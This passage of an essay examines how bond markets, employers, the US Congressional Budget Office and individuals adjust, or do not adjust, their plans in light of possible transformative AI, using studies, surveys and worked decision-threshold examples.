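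Andrews and Farboodi also compared ordinary government bonds with inflation-linked bonds that pay out in the same year. Both would be worthless if humanity went extinct, so a change in that risk should move their prices by the same proportion. Ordinary long-term bonds rose by more, so a change in the risk of extreme outcomes can't be the whole explanation. The difference suggests that investors also expected lower inflation.

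These calculations assume that everyone shares the economy's gains and losses equally. If AI mainly benefits people who own shares, the economy could grow quickly while many workers became poorer. Workers who fear for their wages might put more of their savings into safe bonds after an impressive AI release, which would push yields down. The economist Caleb Maresca modelled this, and Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reprints his abstract. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the return on safe assets falls almost to zero.

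However, theory doesn't settle which way interest rates should move. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that a household's share of AI labour will depend on its wealth when transformative AI arrives. In that model, expecting transformative AI raises interest rates substantially.

Gains for the wealthy could also lower yields without making anyone poorer. Rich households save a larger share of their money than others. If a new AI model makes a shareholder $10 million richer, she might spend $200,000 of it and invest the rest, some of it in government bonds. Andrews and Farboodi credit the economist Ricardo Caballero with a model of an AI boom that works this way.

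Faster growth may also make US government debt safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Hanno Lustig with Kung and Paron, points out that tax revenue rises with the economy while most government spending does not. The paper estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt, then worth about $32 trillion. Investors would accept a lower yield because they would be more confident that the government could repay them without resorting to inflation. But they would lose part of this benefit if Congress used the extra revenue for tax cuts, as it did in the early 2000s.

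If investors were becoming more confident in the government, the price of insurance against a US default should also fall. Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent change in that price around the releases. This counts against the explanation, although the insurance covers only an outright default, not the risk that inflation will reduce the value of what the government repays.

None of these explanations accounts for why yields fell after good news but didn't rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "bad" releases may not have been bad news overall. On another Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 faster releases, and by 0.5 points even around the 13 slower ones.

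### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in these studies were closed, meaning their developers kept control of them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it on their own computers. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) compared 24 closed releases with 23 open-weight ones from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. Long-term yields fell by about ten basis points around the typical closed release and rose by about ten around the typical open one. There was almost no effect when the two groups were combined.

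This contrast is hard to explain if progress in AI lowers yields by itself, because open and closed models use similar technology. It fits better with explanations based on who benefits. Investors may expect closed models to enrich a few companies and their shareholders, and open models to spread the gains more widely. Alternatively, open models may push yields up by leading more firms to borrow to build their own systems.

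The contrast might also be a coincidence. Björkegren found that the rise around open releases was harder to distinguish from the general trend than the fall around closed ones. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later, although this difference is central to Andrews and Farboodi's interpretation. The two studies used different sets of models, so both results could be correct, though neither is well established.

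Björkegren's result removes one puzzle. If every release lowered yields by ten basis points, 30 releases would lower them by three percentage points, which is implausibly large. But if open releases raise yields, the total effect of AI news could be close to zero.

### What a reaction to news can show about belief

Suppose one group of investors lowers its estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome from 0.2% to 0.1%, and another from 5.1% to 5.0%. In the simplest model, yields fall by a tenth of a percentage point in both cases, even though the second group's initial estimate was about 25 times as high. The reaction to a release therefore shows how much investors changed their estimates, but not what those estimates were before or after.

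A lack of reaction would be just as ambiguous. Investors who were sure that transformative AI would arrive in 2035 would learn nothing from a new model that appeared on schedule, so yields would not move. Yields would also not move if investors thought AI was irrelevant.

If AI releases did cause the falls in yields, investors give at least some weight to AI affecting the whole economy, but they need not expect a change as large as the industrial revolution. Andrews and Farboodi use a less demanding definition, counting AI as transformative if it has a large and lasting effect on living standards. Yields might fall by a few basis points merely because investors expect AI to hold down wages or inflation for a decade.

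A bond yield also depends on how much money investors with different views have and how willing they are to bet it, so it doesn't show what any particular investor believes. To find out, researchers could ask several hundred bond fund managers for their probability of transformative AI by 2040 and the 30-year real rate they would expect without it. They could then compare the managers' answers with their bond holdings, as Giglio and colleagues did with investors' expectations of the stock market.

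Without such a survey, anyone who changes nothing because they trust the markets is relying on a vague signal. In the example above, a 20% chance of transformative AI in 15 years (close to what the Forecasting Research Institute's panel implies for AGI by 2039) raises the 30-year real rate by only 0.7 percentage points. The actual rate rose by more than half that amount between March and November 2026.

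## Why do organisations keep planning as before?

Employers expect AI to change their staff numbers very little over the next three years, and the US Congressional Budget Office assumes AI will add only 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Habit and fear of blame may explain some of this caution. Reasonable judgements about laws, customers and labour shortages may also explain some of it, and the best evidence fits this explanation better.

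### Tax advisers who changed their minds but not their hiring

That evidence comes from Germany, where the economists Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar surveyed licensed tax advisers for *Beliefs about Bots* between November 2024 and April 2025. They sent the survey to more than 80,000 email addresses from the official register and analysed 1,736 replies, mostly from self-employed people, whose firms had a median of nine employees. The respondents broadly resembled the profession in age, sex and region, but because so few advisers replied, they may still have differed from the others in how they saw AI.

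Each adviser estimated the share of core tasks that machines could already do in each of four occupations. The economists then showed three-quarters of the advisers, chosen at random, experts' ratings of that share for two or all four of the occupations. The ratings came from the database that Lergetporer and colleagues used in their experiment with workers. They were 100% for tax clerks (who do bookkeeping, payroll and VAT filing), 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors.

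Nearly all respondents had guessed too low, including 99% for tax clerks and 98% for tax advisers. The figure for clerks means little, because their rating was 100% and even a guess of 99% counted as too low. The figure for advisers does show that employers disagreed with the experts. Employers who saw all four ratings raised their estimates by an average of 13 points for clerks and 9 points for advisers.

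The table shows how this change in beliefs affected their expectations and plans.

| Outcome | Employers who saw no ratings | Effect of the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Plan further training for staff | 76% | Up about 5 points |
| Plan to adopt AI tools | 71% | Up 9.4 points |
| Expected change in profit | +10.4% | Up 2.6 points |
| Expected change in wages | +6.3% | Up 0.3 points |
| Planned hires over three years, as a share of staff | 14% | No clear change |
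| Planned dismissals over three years, as a share of staff | 23% | No clear change |
| Posted a vacancy between April and August 2025 | 1.3% | No clear change |

Brüll and colleagues looked up real vacancies because employers don't always do what they tell a survey. The data rule out a fall of more than about 0.2 percentage points in the share of firms with a vacancy, or 15% of the usual rate. But the data probably miss most hiring. A firm with nine employees that plans to hire the equivalent of 14% of its staff over three years will hire about 1.2 people, so roughly one firm in seven should have been looking for someone during those four months. The economists found a vacancy for only about one in 77. If small firms recruit mainly through people they know, some could have changed their hiring without the change appearing in the data.

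### Inertia or a sensible reading?

An employer may reasonably plan to hire clerks even after learning that machines are rated as able to do all of a clerk's core tasks. The rating measures what is technically feasible, which can differ from what is profitable or legal. Accounting software already supported most of a clerk's core tasks before generative AI, yet in 2023 Germany had more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk. Employers therefore had years of experience suggesting that a high rating did not mean they could do without clerks.

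Suppose a firm has four clerks and has been looking for a fifth for a year. If AI saves each clerk an eighth of her time, the firm gains the equivalent of half a clerk and still has work for another. Employers seem to have reasoned this way. After seeing the ratings, they expected the revenue from an hour of a clerk's work to grow by about 7 points more than they otherwise would have. A government schedule fixes many of their fees, so they could raise that revenue mainly by serving more clients. One firm can do this more easily than all of them at once, but the shortage of clerks suggests that some demand was unmet.

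Respondents also explained in their own words why they would keep hiring clerks. A common reason was that clients want confidentiality and a person who will explain things to them.

Training and AI adoption did change, so employers were not completely inert. They may still have been inert about staffing, since booking a course is easier than deciding not to replace a colleague. Researchers could test this by asking employers how many clerks they would hire if the shortage ended. Employers with a considered plan should give a different number, while those following a habit might not. Among firms that already used AI regularly, the ratings slightly lowered both planned hires and planned dismissals, so employers who know the tools may be more ready to adjust their staffing plans.

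The experiment provides much less evidence about transformative AI. The ratings described existing technology and gave no date for anything more powerful. The hiring questions covered three years, but a tax adviser's riskiest commitments last longer. If she expects AI to do most intellectual work by 2035, she has more reason to reconsider buying a retiring colleague's practice than hiring a clerk this year.

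### What executives in four countries expect

Larger firms also expect small changes. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, a loss of seven jobs at a firm with 1,000 employees. British firms expected to make about two-thirds of the cut by hiring more slowly, according to AI News.

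An average of 0.7% could include large differences between firms. For example, the average would be 0.7% if 95 out of 100 firms expected no change and the other five expected to cut 14% of their jobs.

Executives as a group are not planning for the shortest timelines. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Anyone who believed that should expect more than seven job losses per 1,000, even after allowing for slow adoption. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives about a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039, and an executive who shares that view could reasonably expect almost no change by 2029.

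Their experience so far supports caution. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve economists, found that AI's effects on jobs and on productivity across the economy still appeared small in mid-2026, and that most firms used it lightly or not at all. But past effects are a poor guide if AI improves suddenly. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but for an average of only an hour and a half a week, so many may have had little chance to notice what the newest systems can do. Yotzov and colleagues also found that employees were more optimistic than their bosses, and expected AI to *raise* employment at their firms by 0.5%.

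### A budget office that aims for the middle

Public budgeting relies on longer forecasts. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) forecasts the economy and the federal budget for the US Congress. It expects economic growth after inflation to average 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036 (*The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides*, 2026). Its director, Swagel (2026), gave a forecast of 4.2% unemployment in the 2030s in *The Budget and Economic Outlook*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee.

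This forecast does include AI. CBO expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth in most of the private economy over the next decade (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*). Total factor productivity is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, so after ten years the same workers and machines would produce about 1% more than they would without AI's contribution. CBO has not published a figure for later years. It also expects productivity per worker to grow more slowly from 2031 to 2036 than from 2026 to 2030, even though the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system is 2033.

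CBO may still take transformative AI seriously even if its forecast doesn't reflect it, because CBO (2026) aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes. If its economists saw a 20% chance that AI would raise growth to 20% a year and an 80% chance that growth would stay at 1.8%, the average outcome would be 5.4%, but the middle one would still be 1.8%. They could therefore publish the same forecast as economists who had never considered transformative AI.

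CBO also publishes a range, with about a two-thirds chance that growth before adjusting for inflation will average between 2.7% and 5.1% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. Average growth of 10% has less than a one-in-a-million chance if the probabilities follow a bell curve, but the chance could be several per cent if there is a long tail of very fast growth. The range would be the same in both cases, so it can't show how likely CBO considers a transformation.

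A middle forecast is useful for estimating next year's tax revenue, but less useful for decisions about debt or pensions that will last 30 years, because the less likely outcomes may be so different from it. CBO therefore also publishes alternatives. The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025) describes one in which productivity grows half a percentage point a year faster than expected, and federal debt reaches 113% of GDP in 2055 instead of 156%. But all four economic scenarios that CBO published in April 2026 led to larger deficits than its main forecast.

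The table compares these assumptions with deliberately more dramatic ones. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) describes a tool that lets people choose their own assumptions about AI. Anthropic does not predict which of the tool's outcomes is most likely.

| Source | Period | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues | Three years | 0.7% fewer jobs, 1.4% higher productivity |
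| CBO's main forecast | Ten years | Productivity growth up 0.1 points a year |
| Most extreme scenario of Dynan and colleagues | 30 years | Productivity growth up another 1 point a year, 6% fewer workers |
| Anthropic's extreme scenario, according to NPR | Coming years | Growth more than seven times its current pace; nearly 14% of workers lose their jobs to AI |

Pensions show why a planner might accept a dramatic forecast and still not know what to change. The Congressional Budget Office projects that the retirement fund of Social Security, the US public pension system, will run out of reserves in 2032, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. These projections assume that AI will raise productivity by only about 0.6% by then.

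Transformative AI could strengthen or weaken Social Security's finances. If wages rose quickly, the system would collect more payroll tax, while existing retirees' benefits would rise only with prices. If income moved from workers to shareholders instead, it could collect less. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) estimate that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the federal deficit by about 5% of GDP by 2036. They add that other effects of AI, including longer lives that would make pensions more expensive, could cancel more than half of that gain. A pension planner who expects transformative AI soon therefore has reason to prepare for surprises, but no obvious reason to raise or lower contributions.

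### Do the usual explanations for inertia fit?

Many organisations revise their plans only at fixed times. According to CBO's summary, its February 2026 forecast used economic data up to 3 December 2025, so it left out anything that happened to the economy in 2026. But CBO also publishes shorter updates between its main forecasts, so its schedule might delay a revision by some months but can't explain a low figure for AI in the 2030s. Fixed schedules matter even less in a German tax firm, where an owner with nine employees can change her hiring plans whenever she likes.

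Organisations may also stick to a plan because they have already spent money on it. This is a mistake if they continue only to avoid admitting that the money was wasted, but finishing can be the right choice even when starting was wrong. Suppose a university has spent £30 million of the £40 million it needs for a lecture hall, and then decides that AI will cut the hall's value from £50 million to £25 million. It should finish the hall, because spending another £10 million will give it something worth £25 million. Past spending doesn't explain the German hiring plans, though, because the employers had not yet spent anything on the people they planned to hire.

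Fear of blame is a more plausible explanation for CBO. John Maynard Keynes remarked in the 1930s that failing in the conventional way hurts people's reputations less than taking an unusual risk. CBO publishes comparisons of its forecasts with those of the Federal Reserve and two groups of private forecasters. Nobody will single out CBO for missing an AI boom that the others also miss, but if it alone predicts a boom that never comes, Congress may have spent money it doesn't have.

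These errors are expensive. Federal deficits rise by about $300 billion over ten years for every 0.1 percentage point by which productivity growth falls short, according to *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), Huxiu's Chinese summary of an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. The article criticises CBO for counting gains from AI before they have appeared.

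Others think CBO assumes too small a boost from AI. Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of the agency and one of Dynan's co-authors, told Columbia Gorge News that he would assume a bigger one, although he doubted that anyone could know. The Trump administration assumes growth of 3% a year, which Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026) attributes partly to AI. An agency might choose a figure between those its critics favour because it fears blame, or because it has weighed their arguments fairly. Staying close to other forecasts can also make a forecast more accurate, because independent errors partly cancel out.

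Fear of blame is probably not the main reason the German advisers and the executives expected little change in staffing. Most of the advisers were self-employed and had no boss to answer to, and the executives were responding to a survey rather than publishing forecasts under their own names.

In 1981 Staw, Sandelands and Dutton proposed that a threatened organisation takes in less information, concentrates decisions at the top and falls back on familiar routines. They called this threat rigidity. It may help in a familiar kind of crisis, but it is dangerous when circumstances have changed.

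The German employers responded differently. The ratings raised the share who saw automation as an opportunity from 72% to about 77%. They also made employers who had never heard of AI tools for tax work slightly more likely to open a page about these tools. But employers who expect higher profits may not feel threatened, so their response doesn't refute the theory. A translation agency that is already losing customers to AI would be a better test.

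Dependence on customers and regulators is the explanation that best fits both cases. German law requires a licensed adviser to prepare certain documents, such as the accounts and tax returns of limited companies. A firm that automated everything it could would still need licensed staff for those documents, and clients willing to deal with a machine for the rest of its work. Even Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who expects AI to keep improving very fast, told NPR that AI would spread through the economy more slowly.

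The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has to assume in its baseline that current laws generally stay the same. If AI transformed the economy, Congress would almost certainly change taxes and benefits, but CBO can't build those changes into the baseline. Its projections would therefore look conservative whatever its economists believed.

An organisation that relies on a law is also forecasting that the law will last. A tax firm that counts on its licence for protection should follow proposals to change the licensing rules as closely as new AI models.

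### Scenarios, triggers and ways out

An organisation can prepare for several futures without deciding which one will happen. Dynan and colleagues do this for the US budget. In their mildest scenario, AI raises productivity growth by half a percentage point a year for 30 years and everyone's income rises in proportion. In the second, only the richest fifth gain. The third adds job losses. In the fourth, growth is faster still, many workers permanently lose their jobs, and all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital. Dynan and colleagues then look for policies that would be useful in more than one of these scenarios.

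In the exercise's mildest scenario, federal debt after 30 years is 39 percentage points of GDP lower than it would otherwise be. But 30 of those points come from assuming that non-interest government spending will grow more slowly than the economy, an assumption that a single forecast might have hidden. Congress has generally let spending outside the largest benefit programmes keep pace with the economy, so much of the apparent gain could vanish even if AI raised growth as expected.

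Dynan and colleagues gave their scenarios no probabilities because they thought doing so would be exceedingly difficult. But an organisation often needs at least a rough probability to choose between two options. Suppose a tax firm can rent an office for ten years at €60,000 a year, or pay €64,000 a year for the same office with the right to leave after five. The flexible lease costs €40,000 more if the firm stays for ten years, but saves €280,000 if it leaves after five, assuming it would otherwise have to pay the full rent for an empty office. Ignoring interest, the flexible lease is the better choice if the chance of leaving is above 12.5% (40 / 320).

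The owner only has to judge whether there is more than a one-in-eight chance that she will want to leave, because of AI or for any other reason. She doesn't need an exact timeline. The same calculation can show that flexibility is too expensive. If the right to leave cost €20,000 a year instead of €4,000, leaving would save only €200,000 and staying would cost €200,000 extra, so the right would be worth buying only if she thought she was at least as likely to leave as to stay.

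For decisions that can wait, an organisation can name a trigger, an event that will make it change its plans. The tax firm might decide that once an AI tool has prepared 200 returns in a row without needing a correction, it will stop replacing clerks who leave. It should write down the event and the response in advance, because otherwise the partners may decide, when the tool succeeds, that those returns were unusually easy.

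The choice of trigger can determine whether an organisation changes its plans. American output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to Huxiu. Over the same period, total factor productivity, adjusted for how intensively firms were using their workers and equipment, grew by only 0.07%. A budget office that had promised to raise its AI assumption when output per hour grew by more than 2% would have done so, while one that had chosen the adjusted measure would have waited. Carollo and colleagues think the recent improvement probably reflects causes older than generative AI, which suggests that waiting would have been right. But national statistics appear months late, so a trigger based on them might leave too little time to respond if AI advanced as fast as short timelines imply.

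Organisations have used scenarios for decades, and Shell is the most famous example. In the early 1970s its planners described a future in which oil-producing countries forced up prices, and in 1973 and 1974 the price of oil roughly quadrupled. Shell's managers had at least thought about what they would do. But the company is famous because its scenario came true, and it may have coped well for other reasons.

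An experiment would provide better evidence on whether scenario planning works. Researchers could offer a planning workshop to a random half of several hundred firms that were about to sign leases or expand. Three years later, they could compare the two groups' profits and check whether the firms offered the workshop had acted when their triggers occurred. They would also have to count what firms spent on flexibility they never used, because if AI changed little, the firms that had planned as before might come out ahead.

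## When is it reasonable to leave a plan unchanged?

Like the tax firm choosing a lease, a person thinking of changing a plan can work out how likely transformative AI would have to be for the change to be worthwhile. That threshold depends on what the change would gain if transformative AI came and what it would lose if it didn't. Someone who expects transformative AI fairly soon can still be right to change nothing, if the probability they give it is below the threshold.

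### The threshold

Let *p* be the probability that transformative AI arrives within the period in which the plan has to pay off. Suppose changing the plan leaves a person better off by *G* if transformative AI arrives in that time and worse off by *L* if it doesn't. The average gain from changing is *p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L*, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *L* / (*G* + *L*).

An economics student halfway through her degree is thinking of leaving for a job that doesn't require one. If the next ten years are fairly normal, she expects leaving to cost her three years' starting pay (*L* = 3). If transformative AI makes the degree useless, leaving now saves her fees and lets her earn sooner, which she values at one year's starting pay (*G* = 1). The threshold for leaving is therefore a 3 / (1 + 3), or 75%, chance that AI makes the degree useless. If she puts that chance at 30%,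 leaving would cost her 1.8 years' pay on average.

She could also give up her evenings for a few months to learn to use AI tools well. If she counts the lost evenings as a loss of 1 and the skill as a gain of 4 once AI transforms work, the threshold is 1 / (4 + 1), or 20%. The same 30% forecast is above this threshold, so she should learn the tools while keeping her degree.

These values are guesses, but rough guesses are often enough. If leaving the degree might gain her between 0.5 and 2, the threshold is between 60% and 86%, and her 30% is well below that. Learning the tools is a closer call. If the skill might be worth between 2 and 6, the threshold is between 14% and 33%, a range that includes her 30%, so she has more reason to examine her numbers. A value of 4 assumes that people who use AI well will be in demand for some years, which would not be true if AI needed no human help. But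 if the skill would be worth her evenings even without transformative AI, she should learn it however soon she expects that AI to arrive.

Some plans need no change, however likely transformative AI is. A care worker might like her job, be unable to earn more elsewhere, and believe families will still want human carers after transformative AI arrives. Staying would then be her best option whether or not it arrives, so she would make the same decision if she put the chance at 2% or 98%.

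### Two people with the same timeline

Jeff Kaufman, who works on early detection of engineered pandemics, has changed his plans a good deal. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (Kaufman, 2026), he reports that he and his wife drew on their savings to give away 81% of their 2025 income, and he now thinks they should stop paying into their pensions. He gives about a 55% chance that the world will have changed substantially by 2028, mainly because of AI, though he warns readers not to put much weight on his numbers.

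He can afford to be wrong, because the couple would have about $1 million left if they used savings to pay off their mortgage. He calculates that this money and the rent from parts of their house would bring in roughly $100,000 a year before tax. One commenter with far smaller savings felt slightly anxious after reading the post and wondered whether to build a more solid retirement plan instead of giving more.

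Both could be right even if they shared a forecast. Suppose each values the good an extra donation would do at 2 if transformative AI is near. If it isn't, the harm from lacking that money in old age might be 1 for Kaufman and 6 for the commenter. Donating is then the better choice for Kaufman if the probability that transformative AI is near is above 33%, and for the commenter if it is above 75%. If both put the probability at 55%, Kaufman should donate and the commenter should save.

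### Will AI spread slowly?

One reason to leave a plan alone is that a technology can exist for decades before it changes most people's work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish the invention of new AI methods from innovation, which turns those methods into products. Adoption follows when a person or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process by which its use spreads. A sudden advance in methods need not change the economy suddenly, because there are separate limits on how fast the later stages can happen.

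Electricity did not clearly show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. To benefit much from it, factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases doctors had already spotted.

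In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He gives a 25% chance that it would take less than three years after that for AI to actually do half of those jobs, and a 50% chance that it would take less than ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread through the jobs they were useful for, and he thinks AI has spread faster so far. Firms that bought computers also had to find technicians and security experts, but sufficiently capable AI could do that work itself, which would help its adoption. He accepts that regulation is a very strong argument for a longer delay.

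Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI has spread faster than computers did. Trying a chatbot costs far less than buying a computer did, and many people who try one hardly use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. They also point out that much of what an organisation knows isn't written down, so AI can't simply read it. The history of earlier technologies can't settle the disagreement, because none of them could help a firm with their own installation, as AI might.

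Even on Alexander's numbers, a delay in adoption matters a lot for a ten-year plan. If the two estimates are independent, there is a 12.5% chance (0.5 × 0.25) that such AI arrives by 2034 and then takes over half of knowledge work within three years. Other routes, such as arrival in 2028 followed by six years of slow adoption, raise the total chance by 2037, but it is still likely to be well below the chance that the technology exists by then.

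Slow diffusion is a weaker reason to leave a long plan unchanged. If AI took 40 years to transform the economy, the medical student would be 60 and still working when it happened in 2066. Some occupations will also change long before the average one. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that copywriters and translators have already suffered substantial job losses. A young translator who waits to change plans until AI's effects appear in national productivity figures will probably act too late.

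### What can one person do about it?

A person who can't influence whether transformative AI comes may still be able to prepare for it, just as a farmer who can't influence the weather still chooses which crops to plant. Some people leave their plans alone because they lack this control, but that is a good reason only if no preparation would leave them better off afterwards. In that case, *G* would be close to zero.

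Kaufman describes three futures that suggest it might be reasonable to keep saving as usual. His long-term savings would be mostly useless if AI goes very badly, and he wouldn't need them if it goes very well, because everyone would be rich. They will improve his life only if AI turns out not to matter much. Someone could therefore decide to plan for that normal future, since it is the only one their plans affect. Kaufman concludes instead that a normal future has become unlikely, so money set aside for it would do more good as a donation now. Whether to save or give therefore depends on how much good a person thinks the money could do in the meantime.

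The three futures also leave out a lot. In his own forecast for 2028, Kaufman gives 10% to very bad outcomes, 10% to very good ones, and 35% to weird futures that are neither. These weird futures, in which a person's savings or skills might still matter, make up nearly two-thirds of the probability he gives to a changed world (35 / 55). He has trouble seeing how moderately higher savings would help much in a bad one, but Mowshowitz argues in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023) that starting with capital could be very important in some of these futures.

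Even people who want to prepare may not know how. *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That* (Dickens, 2026) argues that either AI progress slows down or superintelligence makes the future radically strange, with no plausible middle ground. Dickens was criticising animal advocates who plan for a world with powerful AI but familiar politics. If he is right, career plans designed for that world also prepare people for a future that won't happen.

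Advice about which jobs are safe from AI has a poor record too. In 2023 Mowshowitz observed that all the earlier predictions about which jobs AI would take seemed wrong. His own suggestion, to learn to code if in doubt, looks less obviously right now that Anthropic's AI writes most of the company's code. One commenter on a forum copy of his post recommended becoming a therapist, tutor or childcare worker. Another replied that AI could probably do the first two jobs within a few years, and suggested plumbing or fitting carpets.

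This uncertainty makes preparation less valuable, but not worthless. For example, a person might have three courses to choose from, only one of which will be useful after transformative AI arrives. They gain 6 if it arrives and they took the useful course, and lose 1 if it doesn't arrive, whichever course they took. If they know which course is useful, taking it is justified when the chance of transformative AI is above 14% (1 / 7). If they have to guess, their average gain if it arrives falls to 2, so the threshold rises to 33% (1 / 3). A person with a 40% forecast should therefore take a course even if they have to guess, while a person with a 20% forecast should take one only if they can find out which is useful.

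### The price of waiting

Another reason to wait is that in a year or two it may be clearer what AI can do and which jobs it is changing. But if preparing takes longer than the warning allows, those who wait won't be ready in time.

Suppose the economics student could wait a year and then know for certain whether transformative AI was coming within her horizon. She would learn the AI tools only if it was, so she would never waste her evenings. But starting late might reduce the benefit by some amount, *c*. Her average gain from waiting is *p* × (*G* − *c*), so starting now is better only if *p* is greater than *L* / (*L* + *c*).

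| Benefit lost by waiting (*c*) | Average gain from starting now | Average gain from waiting | Start now only if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 20% |

The two middle columns use her 30% forecast, with *L* = 1 and *G* = 4 as before. If she would lose a quarter of the benefit by starting late, she should wait. If she would lose all of it, the original 20% threshold applies again and she should start now. Real news is never this reliable, so waiting is usually worth somewhat less than the table shows.

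Someone who plans to learn AI tools can probably do so in a few months, so starting late might do her little harm. Waiting is riskier for someone who wants to become an electrician through a four-year apprenticeship. If he expects only a year's warning before office jobs become scarce, and waits for that warning before he starts, he will still have three years of training left when they do. Many other people may also be applying for the same apprenticeships.

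Carrying on with a plan sometimes means making a new commitment rather than waiting. The medical student who enrols commits herself to years of fees and low pay, so wanting to keep her options open might be a reason not to enrol yet. Kaufman uses option value in this way. He and his wife spent $30,000 on solar panels after his 2024 update, but he now plans no expensive work on the house, because he doesn't want to tie up money when the world could change so much.

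### Ordinary life

People also keep their plans because they value the life those plans give them. Mowshowitz thinks that even people who expect a catastrophe soon should live a fairly normal life. A normal future might still happen, and knowing they are unprepared for it would worry them in the meantime. Their families and colleagues also need them to be ready for it. He argues that living as though there were no tomorrow can be fun for a week or a month, but not for years. He gives the same advice about having children, who he thinks make life better even if the world then ends.

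Sarah, who writes the blog *Longer Ramblings*, describes living in both a fast world, where AI will transform everything within a few years, and a slow one, where there is always next year. She tries to spend most of her time in the slow world because, when a friend gets engaged, she wants to imagine decades of happiness without a silent countdown. She calls this a form of denial. It is fairly harmless for someone who has already thought about her plans and doesn't want to reconsider them every morning, but riskier for someone who has never thought about them.

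This argument applies to activities that people value for themselves, and much less to those they put up with for a later reward. A trainee who hates his exams and is taking them only for a salary in 2040 can't defend them by saying that ordinary life is worth living. If the economics student enjoys her degree, she would lose that enjoyment in both futures by leaving. If the enjoyment is worth 0.5 to her, *L* rises to 3.5 and *G* falls to 0.5, so her threshold rises from 75% to 87.5%. If she dislikes the degree by the same amount, the threshold falls to 62.5%.

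### Whose forecast to use

All these decisions need a probability. People with enough time can start from a prior and update it on the evidence, but most will borrow someone else's estimate. For major decisions, Mowshowitz tells readers to form their own view instead of adopting his or their friends'. That is too demanding for many people, because a week of reading may leave them with a worse forecast than the ones they started from. They can reasonably borrow *p* and supply *G* and *L* themselves, since those depend on things no AI researcher knows, such as how much the economics student enjoys her course or how long she could live without a salary.

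A layperson has most reason to follow experts who mostly agree, regularly find out whether their predictions were right, and have answered the question she needs answered. Weather forecasters usually meet these conditions, but forecasters of transformative AI don't. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a Metaculus question on which forecasters gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. The question concerns exam problems in mathematics, physics and computer science, so a bookkeeper who used that 95% in her career plan would be relying on a forecast about exams. She would do better to ask AI researchers what the systems will be able to do, economists how quickly firms will adopt them, and experienced bookkeepers what clients would trust a machine with.

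People can be tempted to rely on friends and colleagues instead of experts. In *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, the forum user tobyj recalls worrying less in 2018 after a friend assured him that experts expected powerful AI to take at least 40 years. In late January 2020, an accomplished government economist told him that people were overreacting to a new virus in China. Several colleagues agreed, and he was again a little reassured. A few weeks later, his housemate began stockpiling soup on the advice of internet forums, while the others rolled their eyes. In 2022, an AI safety researcher told him that nobody at the researcher's workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, and tobyj began to wonder about his own pension.

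People on the forums were right about the virus, but that one case doesn't show that they are right about AI. In each conversation, tobyj was hearing from a small group whose members had probably influenced each other. His half-formed thought in the pub was better than the confident opinions around him. He suspected that underreacting to a possible pandemic would do much more harm than overreacting, which would justify precautions even if a pandemic was unlikely.

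The majority view is weak evidence about AI, since most people have not studied the question, but there can still be a practical reason to plan as most people do. If transformative AI ruins the pensions or careers of half the population, governments will be under great pressure to help, and someone with an ordinary plan will probably qualify. Nobody can count on this, but it makes an ordinary plan somewhat safer than it looks. Financial markets offer little guidance on how likely transformative AI is, because bond yields are compatible with a wide range of probabilities.

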